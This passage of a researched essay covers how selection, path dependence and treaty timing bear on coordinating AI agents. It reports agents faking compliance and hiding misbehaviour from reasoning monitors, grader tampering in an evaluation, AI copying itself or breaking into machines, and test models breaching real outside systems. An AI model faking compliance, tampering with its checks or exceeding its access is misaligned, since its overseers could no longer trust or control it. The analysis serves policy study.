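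|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Faker |

A weak penalty doesn't cover the cost of compliance. A very strong one backfires because inspectors sometimes punish compliant agents by mistake, while fakers pay a fixed price and avoid punishment altogether. With these numbers, compliant agents grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. The upper limit is

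(d − c) / (ε(1 − c)),

where c is the cost of compliance, d is the cost of faking or escaping, whichever is cheaper, and ε is the inspectors' error rate.

Accurate inspections therefore matter more than severe penalties. If inspectors halve their error rate to 5 percent, the upper limit rises above 100 percent, and compliant agents win even under a total ban on copying offenders. But if faking compliance becomes as easy as complying, no penalty works. An early agreement with harsh penalties and poor inspections could fill the market with agents that only look safe.

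The costs in this example are invented, but Lo and Zhao point to a similar pattern in real training. In a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

Penalties also stop working when people lose control over copying. If helping people reduces agents' growth by 5 percent in each training cycle and brings no special reward, the ratio of fully compliant agents to self-directed ones falls to about 8 percent of its starting value within 50 cycles. Lo and Zhao put a cycle at three months to a year.

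They find that rewards can preserve some compliance without penalties. Copies of one model may all fail together, for example because of a shared flaw. If people then restore only the compliant copies, having some of them helps the lineage survive. When agents can't restore themselves, selection favours a compliant share equal to the chance of such a failure divided by the competitive disadvantage of complying, up to 100 percent. For example, a 2 percent chance and a 10 percent disadvantage give a share of 20 percent. The share falls as agents become better at restoring themselves.

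This insurance has its own collective action problem. Checking which agents deserve help takes effort, while everyone benefits from the good behaviour it encourages, so each person would rather leave the checking to others. Lo and Zhao conclude that people should set up evaluation and targeted rewards while they can still influence which agents multiply, though they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions and not forecasts. The decline may be hard to see at first. In three of their simulated cases, the average compliant share stayed at 87 percent or more through the first human generation after controls ended, although it was heading for between 20 and 48 percent.

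### Breeding or running wild

The self-directed agents in Lo and Zhao's model put their own multiplication first. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) doubt that today's markets produce such agents. People decide which systems to copy, as breeders decide which dogs to mate, and they choose helpful, obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks only conditionally: AI could become gravely dangerous if it "went feral", that is, reproduced and competed without human supervision.

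Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion from biology. Animals want to survive because natural selection eliminated those that failed to look after themselves. A language model doesn't have to keep itself running. Users select AI for its usefulness, which Heylighen thinks makes it submissive. The danger is that it flatters users, for example by encouraging someone's delusions.

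Human control over breeding makes a drive for dominance less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that people get the result they wanted. In the case of the silent calculators, the market kept the agents that cost least to run, and the agents became less useful. Similarly, people who bred pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels challenged the comparison with animals in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment, and warn that breeding may not stay safe. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Farmers selected animals for traits that didn't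 make them harder to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive people and escape.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only move pieces, while an agent with a browser and a cloud account has many more ways to evade its owner's control. Müller and colleagues also argued that so many people copy and alter open-weight models that the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares this to the many medieval farmers who bred crops without a central plan. Boudry accepts that some people will breed AI for harmful ends, just as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, but argues that the harm would come from human intentions, not blind evolution.

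That distinction matters less for value erosion than for fears of a machine takeover. Even if people make every decision in a market, it may fill with addictive products, an outcome hardly anyone would have chosen. But the distinction matters a great deal for coordination. While people choose which agents get copied, others can bargain with them, and they can agree to select for something else. If agents copied themselves without permission, nobody would be in charge of what gets copied.

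Boudry published a shorter version of the essay as a commentary in the journal PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026), which cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines to do so. They admit that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say that the abilities make uncontrolled evolution possible. They want regulation before there is proof, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear energy prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels. The two sides disagree about how close the danger is, but both support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

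Some evidence could help decide between their views. Boudry says deception would be truly Darwinian only if deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations, and if their deceptiveness was inherited and gave them an advantage in the environment where selection takes place. A single incident can't show that. In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. As Brennan and colleagues note, this doesn't establish how the agents acquired the behaviour.

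It would help more if developers of high-impact agents recorded how prompts, memories, tools and model variants descend from one another, as Rana and Singh (2026) propose in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They also propose checking whether a system can create new instances of itself, pass on changes, generate variants, face selection and access outside resources. Records showing that deceptive variants spread despite developers' repeated attempts to remove them would favour Müller and colleagues' view. If deception instead kept declining because developers retrained their models, as Boudry says they do, that would support the comparison with domestic animals.

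But a decline in detected deception could also mean that agents that fake compliance are winning. Boudry mentions that newer models score better on alignment tests, but Lo and Zhao's model would predict that result whether agents were complying or faking. To tell the two apart, evaluators would need tests that developers had never used to train or choose their models. If scores rose on the familiar tests but not on the new ones, developers would have been selecting agents for their ability to pass the familiar tests.

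## Do early choices last?

An agreement reached today would matter little if a few years of competition undid it. Whether it survives depends on path dependence, in which early events keep influencing later outcomes even after their original causes have gone. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they choose at random. Once one side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, joining it becomes safer, and soon everyone does. The winning side needn't be the better one, and paying a few drivers to switch wouldn't change the outcome.

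### A lead that feeds on itself

Arthur's best-known version of the argument, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), is about two technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an obsolete one. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because engineers learn from its use.

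Suppose that the people who prefer B value it 5 units more than A when nobody uses either, and that each earlier adopter adds 0.5 units to a technology's value. If A has d more adopters than B, its lead is worth 0.5d to the next person. Someone who prefers B will therefore choose A anyway when

0.5d > 5, or d > 10.

From then on everyone who arrives chooses A, so its lead can only grow. This can happen even if B is the better technology. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter would get 10 units from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster and would be better for a group of more than 30. Everyone still chooses A, because the first person to choose B would get only 4.

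If the people who prefer A do so just as strongly, the lead moves up and down at random until one technology is 11 adopters ahead, which takes 121 adopters on average. Each technology has an even chance of winning, but persuading five people to adopt A before the contest starts raises A's chance to 73 percent. Once A leads by 40, five extra adopters for B make no difference. By then a government would have to pay more than 15 units to get even someone who prefers B to choose it, and the price rises with every new adopter of A.

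In this model, changing the outcome takes little effort early and much more later, as advocates of early coordination on AI would hope. But this holds only if returns keep increasing. If they level off, both technologies can survive. If returns diminish, as with hydroelectric dams, which cost more to build once the good sites are gone, the market splits about evenly whatever happened first. The model also assumes that switching is so costly that nobody does it, and it leaves out anyone who might own a technology, cut its price or plan ahead.

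Many rules for AI agents lack increasing returns, meaning they don't become more attractive as they spread. Under the agreement against phantom bookings, for example, an operator gives up as much by refraining when 400 others refrain as when ten do, unless somebody punishes cheats. The agreement would have increasing returns if restaurants admitted only agents with a certificate of good conduct, because each restaurant that joined would make the certificate more valuable to operators. An early rule is more likely to last if its designers give people a reason to follow it that gets stronger as more people do.

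### Keyboards and video recorders

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. The inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard to stop the typewriter's metal bars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 and finished the layout, putting all the letters of TYPE WRITER in the top row so that salesmen could type the name quickly. By 1880 the United States had only about 5,000 of these machines. Rival makers soon designed typewriters without the bars that jammed, and some used a layout whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 these makers began to offer QWERTY too.

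David argued that a typewriter was useful only with a typist who knew its layout. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn QWERTY, and as more typists learned it, offices had more reason to buy the machines. Typists couldn't easily relearn, but factories could easily rearrange keys, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system".

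That conclusion relied on wartime US Navy tests of Dvorak, a rival layout from the 1930s. Retraining typists on it seemed to pay for itself within ten days. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis tracked down the Navy report. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they write that August Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the tests himself, and that the report's calculations understated the QWERTY group's progress. In a more careful government test in the mid-1950s, ten typists needed over 25 days of training on Dvorak, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further training, they improved more slowly than a matched group practising on QWERTY.

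This undermines David's claim that QWERTY was the wrong choice, but not the claim that an early choice lasted. The layout is still in use about 150 years later, on devices that have no typebars to jam.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that economists often treat different situations as the same. An early choice may last and do no harm, or it may turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. They think people rarely stay with an inferior option when they know of a better one that is worth the cost of switching, because somebody can usually make money by leading them to it. For example, the owner of a superior technology can sell it cheaply to the first customers and earn the money back from later ones.

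The history of video recorders shows that an early lead can be lost. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. But its first cassettes held only an hour of recording, too little for a film. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling recorders that used the rival VHS format and could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax could by then. VHS overtook Betamax within months and was outselling it by more than two to one by mid-1979. By 1984, every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

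Remington's QWERTY layout and Sony's Betamax both had an early lead, but only QWERTY lasted. VHS offered something buyers plainly wanted, and most households hadn't yet bought a recorder, so they had nothing to relearn or throw away. An AI rule that companies have signed but not yet built anything around could be displaced as Betamax was. The rule becomes harder to replace, more like QWERTY, once engineers, auditors and customers have organised their work around it.

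### Nobody can patent a treaty

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) replies that the remedies Liebowitz and Margolis describe hardly exist in politics. An entrepreneur can patent a better recorder and raise money to sell it, but nobody can do the same with better basic institutions. Competition and learning also do less to eliminate bad arrangements in politics than in markets. Politicians have little reason to accept losses now for a benefit that will arrive after they leave office, and most political systems make existing arrangements hard to change.

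Politics also has increasing returns. A new agency is expensive to set up, its staff get better at running it, and other organisations adapt to it. People who gain authority under a rule can use that authority to strengthen their position. Pierson cites the economist Douglass North's observation that if institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates.

An early licensing law for AI agents might therefore create inspectors, insurers and compliance departments with an interest in keeping it. But Pierson's argument also applies to an early decision to leave agents unregulated, which would create companies with an interest in keeping them that way. The obstacles that protect a law from repeal can also stop it from passing.

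A law can also remain formally in place after people stop following it. This happened to Mawelle's cap on fishing nets, while the village's rule about taking turns lasted. One likely reason is that a fisher who jumped the queue would have met the other crews on the beach, whereas an extra net harmed each of them only slightly.

### An early standard for AI agents

AI companies have already settled on one early standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. It gives agents a common format for using outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's records. SerpApi's *The State of MCP* explains that MCP connects agents to tools, while Google's A2A protocol handles communication between agents.

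In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* also lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business as supporters. Soria Parra's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports that developers were by then downloading MCP's software kits over 97 million times a month. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that agents made 98 times as many MCP tool calls through OpenAI in August 2026 as in January. According to the foundation's project page, nearly 3,000 organisations have contributed.

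Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, and the 98-fold rise may have started from a low base. Still, MCP meets two of David's conditions for lock-in. Agents and tools have to be compatible, and each new tool that supports MCP makes it more useful to agent makers. It is less clear that MCP meets the third condition, that switching is difficult. A coding agent may be able to rewrite the link between a program and a tool in much less time than the weeks a typist needed to relearn a keyboard.

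The standard itself is also still changing. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, describes the July 2026 update as the largest since launch. The update changed how servers handle requests, strengthened authentication (the check on who is making a request) and introduced a formal policy for retiring old features. MCP remained the standard even as its maintainers rewrote important parts of it within 20 months. If that pattern holds, the first wording of a standard may matter less than who gets to revise it. If governments later want agents to carry an identity that survives a restart, for example, a foundation that the main companies already belong to would be a natural place to work out the details.

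MCP is an easy case for coordination because companies gain when their products work with the same tools. OpenAI and Anthropic even built an extension together, released in January 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation credits its own neutral governance for the collaboration. Agreeing on what agents may do with the tools would be harder. A common format also doesn't make anyone obey the rules written in it. For example, website owners use robots.txt files to ask web crawlers to stay away from certain pages, but some crawlers have ignored them.

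### Could values last for a million years?

Some writers expect advanced AI to make certain choices last extremely long. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be developed, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that an institution run by such systems could faithfully pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

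The argument begins with the idea that digital minds could be copied. Writing preserves only a little of what its writers thought, so nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. A stored digital mind could answer such questions, and its owners could keep copies all over the world and compare them to correct errors. Suppose each copy of a bit, a 0 or 1, has a 1 percent chance of flipping before the next check. If three copies fail independently and the majority decides, the chance of a wrong result is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000.

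Even with perfect storage, what an AI wants may drift as it keeps learning about a changing world. The proposed remedy is to reset it. To answer a hard question, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently and compare their verdicts. Systems doing everyday work would often return to a tested state. If some line of thought still caused trouble, the institution could forbid it, even if that ended progress in philosophy.

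Finnveden and colleagues think the case for storage is solid. They are less sure that people can give AI the intended values or rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating. They stress that they are discussing what is feasible, and say little about how likely it is.

The argument assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, or that most of the world's powers have agreed to set it up. Resetting agents, running several copies of each and banning awkward questions all make a system less efficient, but a dominant institution can accept that because it can stop anyone else from building more efficient ones. Among competing agents, selection would favour those whose owners skipped these precautions. The methods could help preserve an order that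 is already settled, but they give little reason to think that an agreement would survive competition it had failed to restrain.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) adds other ways in which early choices could last. Rulers might live indefinitely, or people might design their successors' values and fix their own. Technological change, which has upset many past regimes, would slow once people had invented nearly everything possible. One group might gain power over the whole world. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that whoever first settled a star system could keep it. MacAskill doesn't think the turmoil of past centuries is strong evidence against this, since a system can, like a roulette ball, move unpredictably before it settles.

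The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Death may limit tyranny less than it appears to. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so immortality would help them much less than an army of loyal machines.

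MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds, so that the variance is 100² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2,500. It would fall by a third if events this century shifted the odds to about 79 to 21, in either direction. The expected variance would also fall by a third if this century had a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and a two-in-three chance of settling nothing. The estimate is a personal judgement and fits both cases, but early choices would almost certainly have a moderate lasting effect in the first case and would probably have none in the second.

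Permanence can be reached in stages. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. This is called "lock-in escape velocity". To have a chance of lasting forever, the government must also reduce its risk of losing power in each successive term, and do so quickly enough. If the risk stays at 10 percent per term, its chance of getting through ten terms, or about 10,000 years, is only 35 percent, and it will fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves with each new term, its chance of lasting forever is about 81 percent.

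### Which choice would last?

Even if the technology works as these writers expect, it will preserve the values of whoever controls it when it arrives. The choice that lasts will be the final one before lock-in, and an agreement made now can matter only if it influences that choice.

Today's agreement would have to survive until powerful AI arrives to be the one preserved. If it has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting five years is 77 percent, but its chance of lasting twenty is only 36 percent. Early agreements therefore matter more if powerful AI is close. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own progress, will begin within ten years.

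The eventual winners would also have to be parties to the agreement, or at least sympathetic to it. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far stronger than the rest. If only those who fell behind had made the pact, nobody powerful enough to uphold it would be bound by it. The winners would also face the commitment problem, because they would have to choose to make the agreement permanent just when they no longer needed anyone's consent.

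MacAskill gives the example of the United States Constitution. The founders knew nothing of AI, but the liberal values they wrote into the Constitution have lasted, in modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States led the development of superintelligence and built its new institutions on those values, the founders' choice might last for an extremely long time. Neither condition is certain to be met. The values have also survived partly because each generation of Americans has found reasons to keep them, and if a machine enforced the original wording, Americans would no longer need such reasons.

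An early agreement could also have a lasting effect even if it later broke down. Suppose companies and states agreed to slow the fastest advances, but the agreement collapsed after five years. If it had kept any one of them from getting far ahead, several parties would still have a say in the choice that became permanent.

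## Is it easier to agree before the winners are known, or after a crisis?

Some theorists think parties will find it easiest to agree on rules while nobody can tell who will come out ahead. Others think governments accept binding limits only after they have seen the damage. The two views give opposite advice about when to press for rules on AI agents, and each has treaties that seem to support it.

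### Settling the rules before the deal

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that self-interested people could agree unanimously on a constitution because it is easier to agree on rules than on particular decisions. People voting on a new tax know whether they will have to pay it. When they choose the procedure for all future tax votes, they can't know how often they will lose, so they have a selfish reason to want a procedure that treats losers decently.

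Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan, in *The Reason of Rules* (1985), called this a veil of uncertainty. It describes a real gap in what people know, whereas the philosopher John Rawls had asked people to imagine not knowing who they were. In 1989 the political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international regimes, the rules and institutions through which states manage a shared problem. States often can't foresee how such rules will affect them over the years, and Young thought this made them more willing to accept fair ones.

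How thick does the veil have to be? Suppose two states are racing to build better AI agents. Without a rule, whichever ends up ahead gains 100 and the other gains nothing. A rule that restrains both gives each of them 60. A state that puts its chance of winning at p expects 100p from the race, so it accepts the rule if

100p ≤ 60, or p ≤ 60 percent.

Two states with 55 and 45 percent chances of winning would both sign, so states can know a fair amount about their prospects and still agree. But if each believes it has a 70 percent chance, neither will sign, although they can't both be right. A state that is sure of winning would give up 40 by signing. This is the main difficulty with the argument, because the party that expects to win is usually the one whose signature matters most.

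Brennan and Buchanan expected parties to be less certain how a rule would affect them when it is general and long-lived. Suppose the leading state has a 90 percent chance of being ahead next year, and that this falls by 10 points a year until it reaches 50 percent and stays there. Over the life of a two-year rule its average chance is 85 percent, so it refuses. Over ten years the average is 60 percent, and it can barely accept. This complicates Forethought's proposal to make new global arrangements explicitly temporary. A short-lived rule does less harm if it turns out badly, but today's leader has more reason to reject it. If the leader expects a permanent lead, as it might before an intelligence explosion, a longer rule won't persuade it either. The parties must also expect the rule to hold once they know who is ahead, which brings back the commitment problem.

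The size of the prize matters too. If winning were worth 200, a state would accept the rule only if its chance of winning were 30 percent or less. The two states' chances add up to 100 percent, so at least one state would have a chance of 50 percent or more and would refuse, unless it feared losing more than it wanted to win. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) sees the prize in roughly this way, and attributes growing American and Chinese investment in AI to the technology's potential to amplify a state's power significantly.

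### Waiting for the damage

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue instead that rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and has no incentive to restrain them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights (a model's trained parameters). Companies profit from secrecy and speed. Regulators have far less money than the companies do. The European Union set aside €1 billion to carry out its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion.

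A crisis could break this deadlock because it gives leaders less time, weakens those who would normally block a decision and makes cooperation look necessary. In the example of the two states, a crisis changes the value of winning, while the veil changes how likely each state thinks it is to win. Suppose an accident convinces both states that an unrestrained race has a 25 percent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves even the leader with nothing. Coming out ahead is then worth 75 on average, and a state will accept the rule if its chance of doing so is 80 percent or less. If the risk of disaster is 40 percent, even a state that is certain to lead loses nothing by signing, so a crisis can persuade a confident state when the veil does not.

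The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 is the standard example of a crisis leading to agreement. By that September, states had adopted conventions on notifying one another of nuclear accidents and on helping afterwards. Wilkinson and colleagues write that Cold War tensions had previously blocked such commitments, and they partly credit the International Atomic Energy Agency, which offered a place to negotiate. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board out of an existing forum and agreed on stricter capital requirements for banks.

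Other crises led to much less international coordination. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan. Governments mostly responded separately to COVID-19, which did far more harm. Official figures put deaths at over 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million.

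The amount of harm a crisis causes is evidently a poor guide to how much states will agree on. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the differences to four other factors: whether people see the event as a shared crisis, whether someone has accepted authority to act, whether institutions already exist to carry out decisions, and whether enough of the main players gain from keeping the reforms. All four favored agreement in the banking crisis. It hit every major economy at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries were already in place.

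Agreement may come faster after a crisis, but the terms can be worse, because by then everyone knows who is strong and who is desperate. Lower-income countries had little say in the financial rules that followed 2008, though the crisis had hurt them too. There is also little time to act before attention fades and the old interests regroup. Wilkinson and colleagues think that waiting for a crisis without preparing would probably produce bad rules. They want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on unacceptable risks and give their AI safety institutes formal emergency powers.

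Young didn't treat the two views as rivals. His 1989 article described the veil and also listed shocks and crises among the things that help states agree on a regime.

### Five attempts

The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that early talks and visible harm may not be enough to produce an agreement. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy production. Under the plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

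The 1946 plans for atomic control came less than a year after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* cites them as an example of how a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis can get radical proposals a serious hearing. The horror of the bombings helped get the plan considered but didn't get it signed. The veil argument, that rules are easier to agree on before anyone knows who will win, explains this better. In 1946 everyone knew which country had the bomb, and each side wanted an order of steps that would have left the other exposed.

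The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 was agreed without a disaster to prompt it. Seven of its twelve original parties claimed territory there, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The parties set these claims aside without settling them and banned military bases and weapons tests. Nobody knew which parts of the continent would turn out to be valuable, and this uncertainty may have helped them agree. Uncertainty may also have helped with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and all weapons from the Moon. The United States and the Soviet Union were still racing to the Moon, and neither could be sure of getting there first. But the treaty did not ban the long-range missiles that pass through space on their way to a target, which both countries relied on.

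States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them on a large scale. The ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently and allows "dazzlers", which blind them temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, point out that armies can therefore get much the same effect in battle without the banned weapon.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits CFCs, is a weaker example of states acting after harm than it first appears, because they negotiated it before the cause of the harm was established. Chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and in 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Researchers established that CFCs were causing that loss only around the time of the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later stressed that the parties had acted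 on scientific theory, without measurable evidence of damage. The parties also had reason to expect substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could supply them within about five years if there was a market. The original protocol required only a 50 percent cut in the main CFCs. In 1990, when the evidence was stronger and substitutes were closer, the parties agreed to eliminate these CFCs.

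| Attempt | Was one side clearly ahead? | Had people seen the harm? | What would the parties give up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | Yes | A decisive weapon, or the chance to build one | No agreement |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | No | No | Little | Has lasted |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Not clearly | Hardly | Little | Has lasted |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Partly, since a few countries made most CFCs | Ozone loss, but not illness | A profitable product with substitutes in sight | Has lasted and grown stricter |
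| Blinding-laser ban, 1995 | No | Hardly | Little | Has lasted |

The outcomes in the table are more closely related to how much the parties had to give up than to the timing or the harm. The veil of uncertainty also fits the table fairly well, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of having little to give up, because states that don't yet know how useful something is often don't depend on it yet.

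### What made arms control hold

Scharre and Lamberth come to a similar view from a much longer list. They ask whether states want a limit and can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems, and military value counts for most. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than poison gas, but states have kept them because they are decisive in a way that gas isn't. A limit is easier to keep if it draws a clear line, soldiers can obey it in wartime, each side can see what the other is doing, and only a few states have to agree.

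Simple bans have done better than complicated ones. Before the Second World War, states tried to allow submarines and bombers but restrict their use, and these limits collapsed during the war. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to make almost no difference. In war, states hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind.

Scharre and Lamberth find that acting early can make arms control either easier or harder. A state can give up a new weapon more easily because its armed forces don't yet depend on it and no officers have built careers around it. This resembles Pierson's point about the interests that grow up around an institution. But states may refuse to give up a weapon whose value they don't yet know, and their guesses about the technology may be wrong. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but in the First World War Germany got around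 the ban by releasing gas from canisters. The blinding-laser ban avoided this problem by defining the weapon by its purpose. An early rule for AI agents might likewise work better if it forbade an outcome, such as unauthorised entry into other people's computers, instead of listing today's techniques.

AI does badly on several of these tests. It has countless civilian uses, many parties would have to comply, and "no AI" isn't a clear rule the way "no gas" was. Outsiders also can't easily see what software can do. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that states might agree to limit particular uses.

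Their summary of past attempts lists 44, from ancient Indian prohibitions on poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They rate six as failures and three as short-lived, and say three more collapsed after the Cold War. The outcome of the three oldest is unknown. The other 29, or 71 percent of the 41 with a known outcome, had at least some success.

That figure doesn't show how likely an agreement on AI is. Almost every entry on the list is a limit that somebody adopted, and the list leaves out the Baruch Plan, which was never adopted. If the list included 30 proposals that had failed in negotiation, the success rate would drop to 41 percent. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception, and count 17 years between 1874 and 1938 in which the leading powers met to discuss it, often achieving little.

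The rate also depends on what counts as success. They call the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention generally successful, though the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* defends that kind of judgement by arguing that such conventions still reduce a weapon's impact. Few states have admitted to having biological weapons, and scientists can't openly work on them. This defence would be weaker for AI agents if a single violator could release a harmful variant that spread by itself.

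The argument that agreement is easier after a crisis also has a selection problem. People remember Chernobyl because conventions followed it, and tend to forget accidents that changed nothing. Wilkinson and colleagues partly avoid this by including COVID-19, but they also chose a few famous events.

### Agents that broke into real systems

The events of 2026 are useful because nobody picked them with hindsight. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued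 their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September) reported similar cases at other companies. In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

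These incidents were warnings more than a crisis in Chatham House's sense. They crossed company and national boundaries, but they didn't freeze markets or shut down hospitals. Unlike the banking crisis, they didn't hurt the United States and China equally. All four developers are American, and people could see the incidents as failures by particular companies rather than as a danger the two countries shared.

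### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Fudan University (2026) credited the May meeting with helping to bring AI into more pragmatic talks between the two countries. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more cautious about what the new channels for dialogue would achieve.

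The September meeting produced something more definite. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round by November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Some compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) adds that both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications. There was no binding deal, and *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump intended to leave the regulation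 of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control.

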